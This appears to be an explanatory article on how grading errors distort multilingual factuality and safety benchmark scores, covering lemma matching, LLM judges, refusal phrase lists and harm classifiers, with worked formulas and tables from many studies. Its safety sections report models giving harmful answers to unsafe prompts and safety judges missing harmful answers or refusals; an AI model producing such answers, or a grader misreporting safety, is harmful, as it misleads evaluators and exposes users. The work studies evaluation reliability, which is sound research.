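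The strict grader scores the model 12 points lower in Finnish than in English, although the model's answers are equally accurate in both languages. A loss of that size is realistic, since human markers scored one system's Persian answers 18 points higher than lemma matching did. In the examples with lenient graders, the model's answers are actually 10 points less accurate in Finnish, but one grader gives the two languages nearly equal scores and the other scores Finnish higher.

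Which kind of error matters more depends on how hard the questions are. If the model answers 90% of the questions correctly, reducing *s* from 0.97 to 0.80 lowers its measured score by 15 points, but if it answers only 20% correctly, the same change lowers the score by 3 points. False acceptances matter most when the true score is low. A grader can therefore produce a large gap between two languages on an easy benchmark and almost none on a hard one, even if its error rates are the same on both benchmarks. Anyone who knows *s* and *c* can also solve the formula for *p* to estimate the true score.

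### When the order of models changes

Within one language, a poor grader can still rank models correctly. Rearranging the formula gives

observed accuracy = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1) × p

If *s* and *c* are the same for every model, the published score rises with *p* as long as *s* + *c* is more than 1. The models are still ranked correctly, but the gaps between their scores shrink. With the invented numbers above, a true lead of ten points becomes 9.4 points in English and 7.7 with the strict Finnish grader.

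The ranking of two models can change when the grader's error rates differ between them. Suppose one model answers 75% of Finnish questions correctly in natural sentences, and a matcher accepts 80% of those correct answers. Another model answers only 68% correctly but replies with bare dictionary forms, and the matcher accepts 95% of its correct answers. If the matcher rejects 97% of wrong answers from both, the published scores are about 61% for the first model and 66% for the second, so the model with fewer correct answers ranks higher.

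Grader errors can also rank models in the wrong order when scores are averaged over several languages, because a point of true accuracy in Finnish adds less to the graded average than a point in English. A model with true scores of 80% in English and 60% in Finnish averages 70%, slightly below the 70.5% average of a model with 70% and 71%. After grading with the English and strict Finnish graders, the first model ranks higher, with an average of 63.7% against 63.2%.

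Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *X-FACTR*, found a real case in which the ranking of models changed. They tested early language models on fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Punta Cana is located in ___" in 23 languages. They then trained two versions of one model, multilingual BERT, on more text. For the first, they used ordinary Wikipedia sentences. For the second, they added sentences in which English names replaced the French, Russian or Greek ones, or the reverse. The table gives each version's accuracy in per cent.

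| Language | Ordinary text, local names accepted | Mixed text, local names accepted | Ordinary text, English names also accepted | Mixed text, English names also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.7 | 16.9 |
| Russian | 7.9 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| Greek | 11.5 | 9.3 | 12.7 | 18.4 |

The version trained on ordinary text scores higher than the version trained on mixed text in all three languages if only local names count as correct, but lower if English names count too. For example, given a Greek sentence to complete about what category theory is part of, the version trained on mixed text answered "mathematics" in English. The answer is factually correct but doesn't fit a Greek sentence well, so which reference answers to accept depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure factual knowledge or the ability to write Greek.

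### Broken questions and missing word forms

Jiang and colleagues took unusual care over grammar. Their Russian template for "was born in" contains masculine, feminine and neuter verbs, and a program puts the place name into the right case. Native speakers judged 88% of the resulting sentences natural and correct. To be marked correct, a model's answer has to match the inflected form.

They also sorted a sample of multilingual BERT's errors by type, and the published percentages are enough to estimate *s*. In English, 19.9% of answers counted as correct, and another 2.4% were right but missing from the list of accepted names, like "the Federal Republic of Germany" for Germany. In Greek, 12.0% counted as correct, 3.1% were right but missing from the list, and 0.8% named the right thing with the wrong ending. If all of these deserve credit, *s* is 0.89 in English and 0.76 in Greek, and the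 gap between the languages falls from 7.9 points to 6.4. These estimates are rough, because the English percentages are consistent with a sample of 101 answers marked as errors, only three of which were right. Even in Greek, though, more right answers were rejected because of missing names than because of wrong endings.

MLAMA, a widely used set of similar facts in 53 languages, uses a simpler method. Its developers translated a template such as "[X] was born in [Y]" once per language and inserted the names unchanged. The Russian sentence about the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya therefore has a masculine verb, and the expected answer is "Stockholm" without the case ending that the sentence requires. This can lower a score in two ways. The model may fail an ungrammatical question that it would answer correctly if the grammar were right, which lowers *p*. If the reference list lacks the inflected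 form, the grader rejects a correct answer that uses it, which lowers *s*.

Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, looked at both. They used Google Translate to translate whole English sentences and compared these translations with the templates. They measured the probability Llama-2-7B assigned to the correct ending and to up to 50 wrong ones, rather than having it write an answer. The scores below are the share of facts for which a correct ending ranked first.

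| Language | Templates | Whole sentences | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.512 | 0.586 | +0.074 |
| Czech | 0.579 | 0.670 | +0.091 |
| Ukrainian | 0.488 | 0.525 | +0.037 |
| Croatian | 0.707 | 0.704 | −0.003 |
| Danish | 0.568 | 0.640 | +0.072 |
| Spanish | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 0.587 | 0.765 | +0.178 |
| Indonesian | 0.547 | 0.786 | +0.239 |
| Chinese | 0.020 | 0.059 | +0.039 |

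Both kinds of question used the same accepted answers, with and without endings, so the gains come from the questions' wording and not from more lenient grading.

Repairing grammar can't be the main reason for the gains, though. The largest gains were in Vietnamese and Indonesian, which inflect little, and Croatian gained nothing although its nouns have as many cases as Czech nouns. Many templates contained the wrong word. The Czech one for "capital" used *kapitál*, which means money, and correcting it raised the score on naming a country's capital from 0.52 to 0.89. Google Translate also added helpful detail, such as making clear that a title belonged to a film.

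One test covered only sentences about women's births and deaths, where the templates always used the wrong verb form. With whole sentences, which mostly used the feminine verb, the score rose from 0.375 to 0.591 in Czech but fell from 0.311 to 0.246 in Ukrainian. These subsets are small, and the Croatian percentages are consistent with a subset of just 33 facts.

Semenov and Sennrich also report that scores rose more where translation quality, as measured by COMET, improved more. But the quality gains in their table match the score gains to within 0.001 in all nine languages, so the table probably contains the wrong figures.

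The evidence about missing word forms is more direct. When the answer should have an ending, the model ranked the inflected form 6 to 9 places above the uninflected one in the four Slavic languages, even after the ungrammatical templates. MLAMA's rule accepts only the uninflected form, so it would count many of these facts as unknown. In Russian, the inflected form's lead grew from 5.8 places to 8.6 when the question was fluent, so a benchmark that fixed its questions but not its reference answers could lose part of the benefit. In Czech, the lead shrank slightly, from 8.5 places to 7.6.

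Accepting alternative names, including English ones, raised the whole-sentence scores further, to 0.633 in Russian and 0.709 in Czech. Together, better questions and longer lists of reference answers added 12 points in Russian and 13 in Czech, although the model itself did not change.

Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, and current models may handle clumsily worded questions better. The scores also can't be compared across languages, because each language has its own set of facts, from fewer than 2,000 in Croatian to about 6,600 in Russian.

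### The same answers under two graders

When two graders mark the same answers, *p* can't differ, so any change in the gap between languages comes from the grading. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, provide such a comparison as a by-product of a study of why models fail to recall facts. Sixteen open models answered questions from MKQA, a set of real English search queries with translations into other languages. Exact match and an LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, both graded the answers. These are the averages over all the models, in per cent:

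| Language | Exact match | Judge | Exact match as a share of judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.3 | 28.4 | 64 |
| Spanish | 13.3 | 23.1 | 58 |
| Russian | 8.1 | 18.9 | 43 |
| Arabic | 4.3 | 13.0 | 33 |
| Korean | 3.5 | 14.4 | 24 |
| Japanese | 3.7 | 16.6 | 22 |
| Chinese | 2.7 | 18.4 | 15 |

If the judge were always right and exact match never accepted a wrong answer, the last column would equal *s* for exact match. Exact match rejects a larger share of correct answers in Russian and Arabic than in English, as expected if word endings cause mismatches. But it rejects the largest share in Chinese, which has almost no inflection. Names with several transliterations and different date formats are more likely causes there. Chinese ranks last under exact match but scores almost the same as Russian under the judge.

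The gap between English and Russian scores is similar under both graders, 10.2 points with exact match and 9.5 with the judge, because exact match also rejects many correct answers in English, where there are more of them to reject. The relative difference depends much more on the grader. The models seem to know 2.3 times as much in English as in Russian under exact match, but only 1.5 times as much under the judge.

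The judge makes mistakes too. One of the researchers checked 200 of its verdicts on answers by Llama 3.1 8B in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. The researcher agreed with 93% of them (kappa 0.86), and 13 of the 14 disagreements were false rejections. Five of these were for answers that gave only the year when the reference was a full date, which is a matter of grading policy rather than grammar.

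Even so, Sok and colleagues estimate that the judge underestimated the model's ordinary accuracy by 6.3 points. The check contained roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers, but in the full set the judge rejected nearly four answers in five, so even a small error rate among rejections lowers the score noticeably. The judge's average score in the four languages was about 21%, so the true figure would be nearer 28%, and *s* would be only about three quarters. That estimate is based on just four wrongly rejected answers out of 48. The check also left out Russian and Arabic, so it can't show whether the judge is equally strict in those languages.

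### Short factual questions with an LLM grader

SimpleQA, an English benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, uses an LLM judge, which *HalluLens* (2025) describes as a ChatGPT model with a written prompt. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) is a Korean benchmark of the same type. SimpleQA measures, among other things, the share of correct answers among the questions that the model attempted. A grader can inflate this share by mistaking wrong answers for refusals. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 30 wrong and declines 20, for a score of 62.5%. If the grader mistakes ten hesitant wrong answers for refusals, the score rises to 71.4%. A judge that misreads Finnish phrases for "I'm not sure, but" as refusals more often than English ones could overstate the model's accuracy in Finnish.

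*CUS-QA* (2025) provides the clearest validation of graders by language. Its questions about local knowledge come from native speakers in Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. People marked whether each answer was correct, and the table shows how well several graders' scores correlate with those marks on text questions. BLEURT is a neural metric trained on human ratings.

| Grader | Czech | Slovak | Ukrainian |
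|---|---|---|---|
| Llama as judge | 0.893 | 0.867 | 0.884 |
| chrF | 0.716 | 0.649 | 0.625 |
| BLEURT | 0.682 | 0.562 | 0.577 |
| ROUGE | 0.656 | 0.575 | 0.147 |

All three languages are Slavic and fusional, and the judge does well in each. ROUGE fails only in Ukrainian, the only one written in Cyrillic. chrF, which compares letters in any script, still works there, so ROUGE probably fails because the version used discards Cyrillic letters, not because of Ukrainian grammar. Correlations within each language can't show whether the judge has the same *s* and *c* in all three, but they do show that a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones in a richly inflected language.

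### Grading long answers claim by claim

A biography or an account of a hurricane may contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong. FActScore, an English method from 2023, grades such texts in three steps. An LLM splits the text into short claims, a search program finds passages about each claim, usually in Wikipedia, and an LLM decides whether the passages support it. The score is the share of claims with support:

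score = supported claims / all claims

*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) describes a recent version in which one LLM both splits answers into claims and checks them. It receives each claim with the five best paragraphs and checks whether at least one of them supports the claim.

The splitting step has to produce claims that make sense on their own. In Turkish this can mean adding a subject that the original sentence leaves out. *Ayşe, Ali'yle 1975'te tanıştı. Ankara'da doğmuştu* means "Ayşe met Ali in 1975. She had been born in Ankara", but the second sentence has no word for "she", and the verb would be the same for a man. If the LLM writes "Ali had been born in Ankara", the checker may reject a claim that the original text never made. The LLM may also leave two facts in one claim, so that an error in one loses the credit for both.

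In the search step, a claim containing the Finnish word *Turussa* ("in Turku") has to lead to a page about *Turku*, which a program that looks for identical words will miss. Search programs that lemmatise words or compare embeddings can find the page, but they have the same weaknesses here as elsewhere. In the final step, the LLM must not treat *muutti Turusta* ("moved from Turku") as support for *muutti Turkuun* ("moved to Turku").

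The success rates of the last two steps multiply. If the search finds evidence for 85% of the true claims in Finnish, and the checker accepts 95% of those, *s* is 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.81. If the rates in English are 98% and 97%, *s* is about 0.95. The same text would then score lower in Finnish even if every claim in it were true.

The search can also fail because the evidence doesn't exist in that language. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied FActScore to several languages and examined whether it works with non-English Wikipedias. Evidence for a true claim about a Finnish mayor may exist only in Finnish, and evidence for one about an American actor only in English. Checking claims against sources in both languages would reduce this problem, but the checker would then have to compare text across languages.

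*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) tests the whole scoring procedure by using the model's own text as the source of evidence. Every claim should then have support, but the score didn't always reach 100%. Any shortfall must come from splitting the text into claims, searching for evidence or checking the claims, and developers can measure it in each language without human markers. The test can't reveal false acceptances. The paper also compares languages on the assumption that the checker works equally well in all of them, which it states is not accurate in practice.

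*The Chronicles of RiDiC* also tried claim-by-claim grading in Chinese and concluded that grading long answers remains difficult, especially outside English. Chinese hardly inflects, so difficulty grading Chinese answers is not evidence of whether word endings cause grading errors.

Another approach leaves the text whole and marks the false passages. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), also called Mu-SHROOM, was a competition to detect such passages in 14 languages, including Finnish, Czech, Basque and Arabic. Inflection can cause a different problem here. If an LLM flags "Turku" as false but the text has *Turussa*, a program searching for the flagged word won't find it. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes an entry that used fuzzy matching to match the passages it flagged with those that people had marked. That should help with changed endings, but it could also mark a similar word elsewhere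 in the text.

### How much the choice of checker matters

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the checking step alone. The study covers English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a close relative of Czech and Slovak with about 25,000 speakers in Germany. Nine open models turned lists of facts about Czechia and Slovakia into sentences, and LLM judges rated from 1 to 5 how faithful the sentences were to the lists. The judges were given the evidence, so search failures could not affect their ratings.

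| Language of the text | Kimi K3, all models | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all models | Kimi K3, two largest models | DeepSeek V4 Pro, two largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.87 | 4.78 | 4.97 | 4.89 |
| Czech or Slovak, matching the facts | 4.77 | 4.66 | 4.97 | 4.87 |
| Upper Sorbian | 3.46 | 3.26 | 4.85 | 4.55 |

For the two largest models, both judges, Kimi and DeepSeek, gave Czech and Slovak texts practically the same marks as English ones, despite the two languages' many case endings. In Upper Sorbian, which has similar grammar but far less text online, the same models lost 0.12 points with Kimi as the judge and almost three times as much, 0.34 points, with DeepSeek.

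Upper Sorbian made up a quarter of the texts but accounted for 80% of the 3,337 cases in which one judge gave a 1 and the other a 5. In many of these cases, the judges disagreed mainly about whether the text was in the wrong language or merely copied the list. The instructions penalised both faults as well as factual errors. Weighted kappa between the judges was nevertheless higher in Upper Sorbian (0.71) than in English (0.47), because nearly all the English texts got a 5.

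The choice of judge also affected the answer to the study's main question, whether models are less faithful to facts they have reason to doubt. When the researchers swapped names and dates to make the facts false, faithfulness fell by 0.05 points when Kimi was the judge and by 0.18 when DeepSeek was. Kimi agreed better with human marks, with a weighted kappa of 0.71 on a fresh sample compared with 0.35 for DeepSeek, though these figures combine all four languages. Kimi also gave higher scores than people did, by 0.35 points when the facts were true and by 0.16 when they were false. If a judge is biased towards true statements even when its only task is to compare two texts, it may also be biased towards languages in which it has learned more of the facts.

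None of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian. They were native or near-native speakers of Czech and Slovak, which are close enough to Upper Sorbian for them to follow the facts. They were less able to tell whether a text was proper Upper Sorbian or Czech with a few changed endings, the kind of question on which the two judges differed most.

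## How grader errors change safety comparisons

A safety grader usually has no reference answer to compare a reply with, which a factuality grader can use. In a safety test, the model replies to a set of prompts, many of which ask for something harmful. The grader sorts the replies into classes, and the published score is the share in one class, such as refusals or harmful answers.

The simplest grader searches each reply for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts any reply without one as a failure to refuse. A second kind, the harm classifier, is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *Bielik Guard* (2026) introduces classifiers for Polish and describes several others, including Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. The third kind is an LLM judge. In *RedVox* (2026),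 a test of speech models, GPT-5.5 judges separately whether a reply relates to the request, whether it is safe and whether it refuses.

Poor grading in a language can shift a model's safety score for that language in either direction. The model looks more dangerous than it is when the grader misses refusals, and safer when the grader misses harmful content.

### Phrase lists and verbs that contain "I can't"

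In English, "I can't" stays the same whatever verb follows it, but Turkish builds that meaning into the verb. In "Bu konuda yardımcı olamam" ("I can't help with this"), *olamam* divides into *ol-a-ma-m*, or be-able-not-I. A model may also write *olamıyorum* ("I'm not able to") or *olamayacağım* ("I won't be able to"), or use other verbs, as in *veremem* ("I can't give") and *paylaşamam* ("I can't share"). A list of refusal phrases translated one by one from English would contain only some of these forms. Searching for the part they share doesn't work well either, because the *-ama-* of *olamam* becomes *-amı-* in *olamıyorum* and *-eme-* in *veremem*, and the same letters occur in unrelated words such as *zaman* ("time") and *ödeme* ("payment").

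Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in both English and Turkish, so the true non-refusal rate is 10% in each language. Suppose also that neither language's list of refusal phrases matches any reply that isn't a refusal. If the English list matches 95% of the refusals, the measured non-refusal rate is 14.5%. If the Turkish list matches only 60%, the measured rate is 46%.

A well-made list of Turkish refusal phrases would do better, because models tend to reuse a few stock refusals. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), which uses a list designed for English, suggests collecting refusals from a sample of replies and extracting their most frequent openings. But the verb usually comes last in a Turkish sentence, so the opening of a refusal may be only *bu konuda* ("on this matter"), which could just as well begin a helpful answer.

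The problem affects some agglutinative languages more than others. In Kazakh, a relative of Turkish, "I can't help" is *көмектесе алмаймын*, where *алмаймын* ("I can't") is a separate word that can follow any verb. A list with that one entry would catch many refusals.

A Kazakh refusal rate from a phrase list is hard to interpret. In *KZ-SafetyPrompts*, Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-4o 1,001 Kazakh prompts in the style of children and teenagers, and used a list of Kazakh, Russian and English phrases to detect refusals. The refusal rate was 28.2% overall, ranging from 5.5% for prompts about family to 53.8% for those about illegal activities and regulated goods. The researchers warn that the list may miss indirect, polite or idiomatic refusals. If the list caught only 60% of refusals, the true rate would be 47%.

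The list may also have overcounted refusals, because it treated safety warnings and referrals to support services as refusals. This may be why half the replies about health counted as refusals, even though that category includes harmless questions, such as whether it is normal to feel dizzy on standing up. The 28.2% figure can't show whether GPT-4o is less safe in Kazakh, because Zaghouani and colleagues had no human labels for the replies and reported no results for the English versions of the prompts. They still conclude that the results show safety gaps that English tests don't capture.

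A trained detector can replace the list, but it also needs suitable data. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested an existing multilingual refusal detector on ten African languages and English, and its F1 was below 70 out of 100. They trained a new one that scored above 90. On models' replies to unsafe prompts, the old detector found few refusals in most of the African languages, and the new one found more.

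The old detector probably missed real refusals, since its developers hadn't trained it for African languages and it could process only the first 512 tokens. But the new detector may count refusals that didn't happen. It receives both the prompt and the reply, and in its training and test data, every unsafe prompt comes with a refusal and every safe prompt with a helpful answer. It could therefore score above 90 just by recognising unsafe prompts, and it would then report a refusal for each one, whatever the model replied.

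### When the grader looks for harm

The formula for observed accuracy also applies to a harm classifier or judge, with harmful answers in place of correct ones. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Turkish, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones in each language. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 60% in Turkish, the measured harm rate is 10.8% in English and 7.8% in Turkish. The model looks safer in Turkish only because the judge misses more harmful answers there. With the phrase lists above, the same model would have looked about three times worse in Turkish than in English.

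Harm classifiers also err in different directions. Azime and colleagues tested them on requests in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Three native speakers had labelled each request as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while most other classifiers tended to flag harmless ones. Nearly half the classifiers had an F1 of 53.1 or less. The closed general-purpose models made far fewer errors of both kinds, although DeepSeek V4 Flash still did about 15 points worse in the African languages than in English. These results concern requests, and a classifier may behave differently when it grades answers.

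Automated judges sometimes return no verdict. In a trial with 50 prompts per language, Azime and colleagues found that up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked, because the judges' safeguards stopped them from processing the text. If the most harmful answers are the most likely to be blocked, and researchers leave out the blocked cases, the reported harm rate will be too low.

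### Replies that neither refuse nor help

A model that performs poorly in a language may respond to a harmful request with gibberish or answer a different question. Such a reply is harmless, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the request as harmful. The reply's effect on the score depends on the judge's instructions. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judge to count incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical answers as safe. Under *RedVox*'s three questions, the same reply would count as safe but unrelated to the request, so a reader could tell it apart from a refusal.

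*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could summarise the aim of harmful requests. They did so correctly for 99.2% of the English requests but for only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Their average rate of harmful answers was 64.3% in English and 52.7% in the other languages, which makes the models look safer in those languages.

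An automated audit classified 70.1% of the harmless answers in English as genuine refusals, compared with 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages. Failed or evasive replies made up 23.8% of the harmless answers in English and between 37.5% and 71.2% in the other languages. These figures are uncertain too, because the audit also relied on an automated grader.

Azime and colleagues told their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, not to treat incoherence as evidence of safe behaviour. Under this rule, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.0 out of 100 for handling risk in English and 32.2 in African languages, while its score for language quality fell from 74.1 to 8.4. Counting incoherent answers as safe would have hidden at least part of the drop in the risk score.

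*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten countries, including South Korea, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and reports irrelevant and incoherent replies as a separate rate. Among 27 models developed for local markets, those with fewer harmful answers tended to have more irrelevant or incoherent ones (correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation arises because a reply can't be in both classes, but it also suggests that some models had low harm rates because they failed to engage with the request.

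### The joint testing exercise

The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) provides the most detailed comparison of a safety judge with people. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and annotators from the institutes checked its verdicts.

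| Language | Word formation | Judge and annotators disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | agglutinative | 18.9 |
| Telugu | agglutinative | 15.0 |
| Mandarin | almost no inflection | 10.6 |
| Farsi | lightly inflected nouns, richer verbs | 8.9 |
| French | fusional | 8.3 |
| Korean | agglutinative | 6.7 |
| Swahili | agglutinative | 5 or less |
| Cantonese, English, Malay | little inflection | 5 or less |

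Some of these disagreements are large enough to distort a comparison between languages. The annotators' labels put acceptability in every language within roughly 10 to 15 points of English, so a judge that erred in 15% or more of cases could create or hide a gap of that size. The institutes avoided this problem by using the human labels for their published safety scores.

The percentages don't show which way the judge erred, but the Japanese team published the full counts for one set of 400 prompts:

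| Japanese answers classed as | Model 1, annotators | Model 1, judge | Model 2, annotators | Model 2, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 81 | 41 | 30 | 11 |
| Acceptable refusal | 152 | 67 | 224 | 150 |

The annotators agreed whenever the judge labeled an answer unacceptable or a refusal, but the judge missed many answers that belonged in those categories. It identified about half of Model 1's unacceptable answers and just over a third of Model 2's. A harm score from this judge would have put Model 1 at 10% instead of 20%, making it look safer than it was. A refusal score would have put the same model at 17% instead of 38%, making it look less safe. Both biases from the invented examples therefore occur here, with one judge in one language.

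These counts don't measure a judge's ability to read Japanese, because many of the answers weren't in Japanese. The team notes that 62% of the outputs on this set of prompts were in English. In Telugu, one model answered in English more than 75% of the time. The annotators could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. Several languages had only one annotator.

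The prompts also differed between languages. The Cantonese and Farsi tests left out attempts to make a model ignore its instructions, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that included them. The lower figures for Cantonese and Farsi may partly reflect easier material.

Most of the causes of disagreement that the annotators describe have little to do with grammar. The most common, which also occurred in English, was that the judge accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the reply. Farsi refusals often began with an explanation, and sometimes the model offered a legal alternative without saying that it couldn't help. The teams also saw models avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean and Japanese, which they attributed to politeness.

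People can identify such indirect refusals when their instructions ask for them. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two annotators agreed on whether a refusal was explicit or implicit in 97.4% of 77 cases (kappa 0.82). But the Korean team's four reviewers in the joint exercise often disagreed on yes-or-no labels, and one reviewer sometimes gave a different label the second time. Some of a safety judge's apparent errors are therefore disagreements about where the boundary between labels lies.

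### Checks in other safety benchmarks

Newer judges have done better. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, GPT-5's safety verdicts agreed with human ones 93.4% of the time on average, and agreement varied only from 91.4% to 95.8% across ten languages. The three-judge panel in *When Safety Speaks a Language* reached about 94% agreement.

A judge that has high agreement with people can still miss many harmful answers. Suppose a judge flags 10 of every 100 answers as harmful and passes 90, and people disagree with 6% of the verdicts in each group. Then 9.4 of the flagged answers and 5.4 of the passed answers are harmful, so the judge has caught only 64% of the harmful answers, about the same as the weak Turkish judge in the invented example.

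*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) is a good example of how grader errors can exaggerate differences between languages. Native speakers translated 500 English prompts into 12 South Asian languages, including Telugu, Tamil, Kannada and Malayalam, and ten models answered them. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Answers to all 12 versions of a prompt got the same label in 12.8% of cases, which Pattnayak and Chowdhuri take as evidence that models' safety varies greatly by language.

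For the study, people also labeled 3,000 of the answers, and the average kappa across languages was 0.63. Given how common each label was, that corresponds to roughly 76% raw agreement. If disagreements occurred independently in each language, a prompt whose answers all deserved the same label would get that label for all 12 answers less than 4% of the time. Errors on translations of the same prompt are surely not independent, so this calculation overstates the effect. But it shows that inconsistent grading could account for much of the inconsistency that the study attributes to the models.

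Türkiye's scores are among the safest in *XL-SafetyBench*. GPT-5.4 gave harmful answers to 33.8% of the Turkish prompts, compared with 40.4% of the American and 63.8% of the Emirati ones. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with people on 82.9% of 700 answers (kappa 0.66), but those answers came from seven countries that didn't include Türkiye. If the judge caught every harmful answer in English but only 84% of those in Turkish, the American and Turkish scores would differ this much even if the true rates were equal. Each country also had its own prompts, so the scores wouldn't be directly comparable even with a perfect judge.

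For its questions about local culture, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) uses PolyGuard to grade English answers and Gemma 3 27B to grade answers in Southeast Asian languages. Almost all the models tested had lower safety scores in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, but on the cultural questions the gap may partly reflect stricter grading by Gemma. One of the two exceptions was Gemma 3 27B, which was grading its own answers.

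Many earlier studies provide even less evidence of grader accuracy. *All Languages Matter* (2023) compared ChatGPT's safety verdicts with those of two annotators on 4,000 answers in eight languages, but the only language skill it mentions for the annotators is proficiency in English. The review by Doğruöz and colleagues lists studies that did not compare their graders with human judgments, and others that reported one figure for all languages combined.

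### Whether word forms cause the errors

None of these studies separates the effect of morphology from the effects of scarce data, translation and culture, so the claim that rich morphology distorts safety scores is an inference. It is strongest for phrase lists, because a list without *olamıyorum* will miss any refusal that uses that form and contains no listed phrase. But none of the studies counts how many refusals a list misses because of word endings.

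In the available comparisons, disagreement rates for judges don't follow how languages form words. Japanese, Telugu, Korean and Swahili are all agglutinative, but one of them had the highest disagreement rate in the joint exercise and another had one of the lowest. Mandarin, which has almost no inflection, had more disagreement than Korean.

The human check in *AfriGuard* supports the same conclusion. Reviewers accepted 95% of the judge's combined labels for safety and language quality in Amharic and 94% in Swahili, but only 87% in Yoruba, whose words are mostly single morphemes. All three figures may be too high because the reviewers were checking labels the judge had already assigned, but that wouldn't explain why Yoruba had the lowest rate.

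To examine one possible link between word forms and safety scores, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ran 5,000 prompts through two multilingual tokenisers. They found no unknown tokens in any of the 12 languages, only differences in how finely words were split, so models could probably process the scripts. But GPT-4o, the judge, uses neither tokeniser, and the check doesn't show whether finer splitting led to wrong verdicts.

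A model needs more than general knowledge of a language to judge safety well in it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared judges in four languages and found that the best judge in one was not necessarily the best in another. Tiny Aya scored highest of the judges on a Korean knowledge test but was the worst at judging the safety of Korean text. A judge can therefore fail in an inflected language for reasons unrelated to inflection or a lack of training text.

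The joint exercise includes one error that looks morphological. A Swahili reply began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), and the judge labelled it as no refusal. *Siwezi* combines "I", "not" and "can" in one word, so the judge may have misread it. But this is a single example, and the Kenyan team reports that the judge found significantly more refusals in Swahili than the human annotators did. It would have found fewer if it regularly overlooked *siwezi*.

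## Checking and correcting a grader for each language

Finding out how often a grader errs in Finnish requires someone who reads Finnish to mark some of the answers it graded. Many researchers skip this step or do it for only some of their languages. For their survey of multilingual judging, Doğruöz and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-technology papers, and found 650 that mention LLM judges. Only 49 of these also mention multilingual or low-resource work, and 33 of the 49 use a judge to evaluate output in such settings.

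Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human marks or other trusted labels, 2 tested only its consistency and 8 didn't check it at all. One of the eight used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and cited earlier work on its multilingual coverage instead of testing it. The survey's appendix doesn't support its conclusion that researchers still validate judges mostly in English. Of the 23 papers that compared the judge with trusted labels, 15 did so for every language they used, 3 for some and 2 only for English, while 3 didn't say. Some of the 15 reported one figure for all their languages combined, which can hide poor results in one of them.

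### Labelling a sample

A check that supports comparisons between languages has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of each model's answers in each language.
2. Have native speakers mark the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts.
3. Estimate *s*, the share of correct answers accepted, and *c*, the share of wrong answers rejected, with an interval for each.
4. Correct the scores, and only then compare languages.

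Labelling equal numbers of passed and rejected answers turns up more errors, but it distorts the error rates unless the counts are weighted. Suppose a grader passes 569 of 1,000 Finnish answers, and speakers mark 100 of those and 100 of the 431 rejected ones. They find that 98 of the passed answers and 32 of the rejected ones are correct. Dividing 98 by 130 gives *s* = 0.75, but the right figure is 0.80, because each passed answer in the sample represents 5.7 answers and each rejected one represents 4.3.

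Human annotators can also be stricter in one language than in another. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that in the safety institutes' joint exercise, Singapore's institute gave the other teams detailed annotation guides. Such guides help, but having a few bilingual annotators mark answers in both languages would show whether the teams apply the same standard.

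The usual approximate 95% interval for *s* is

s ± 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

where *n* is the number of correct answers in the sample. If the grader accepts 80 of 100 correct answers, the interval runs from 0.72 to 0.88. With 320 of 400, it runs from 0.76 to 0.84. Halving the width takes four times as many answers.

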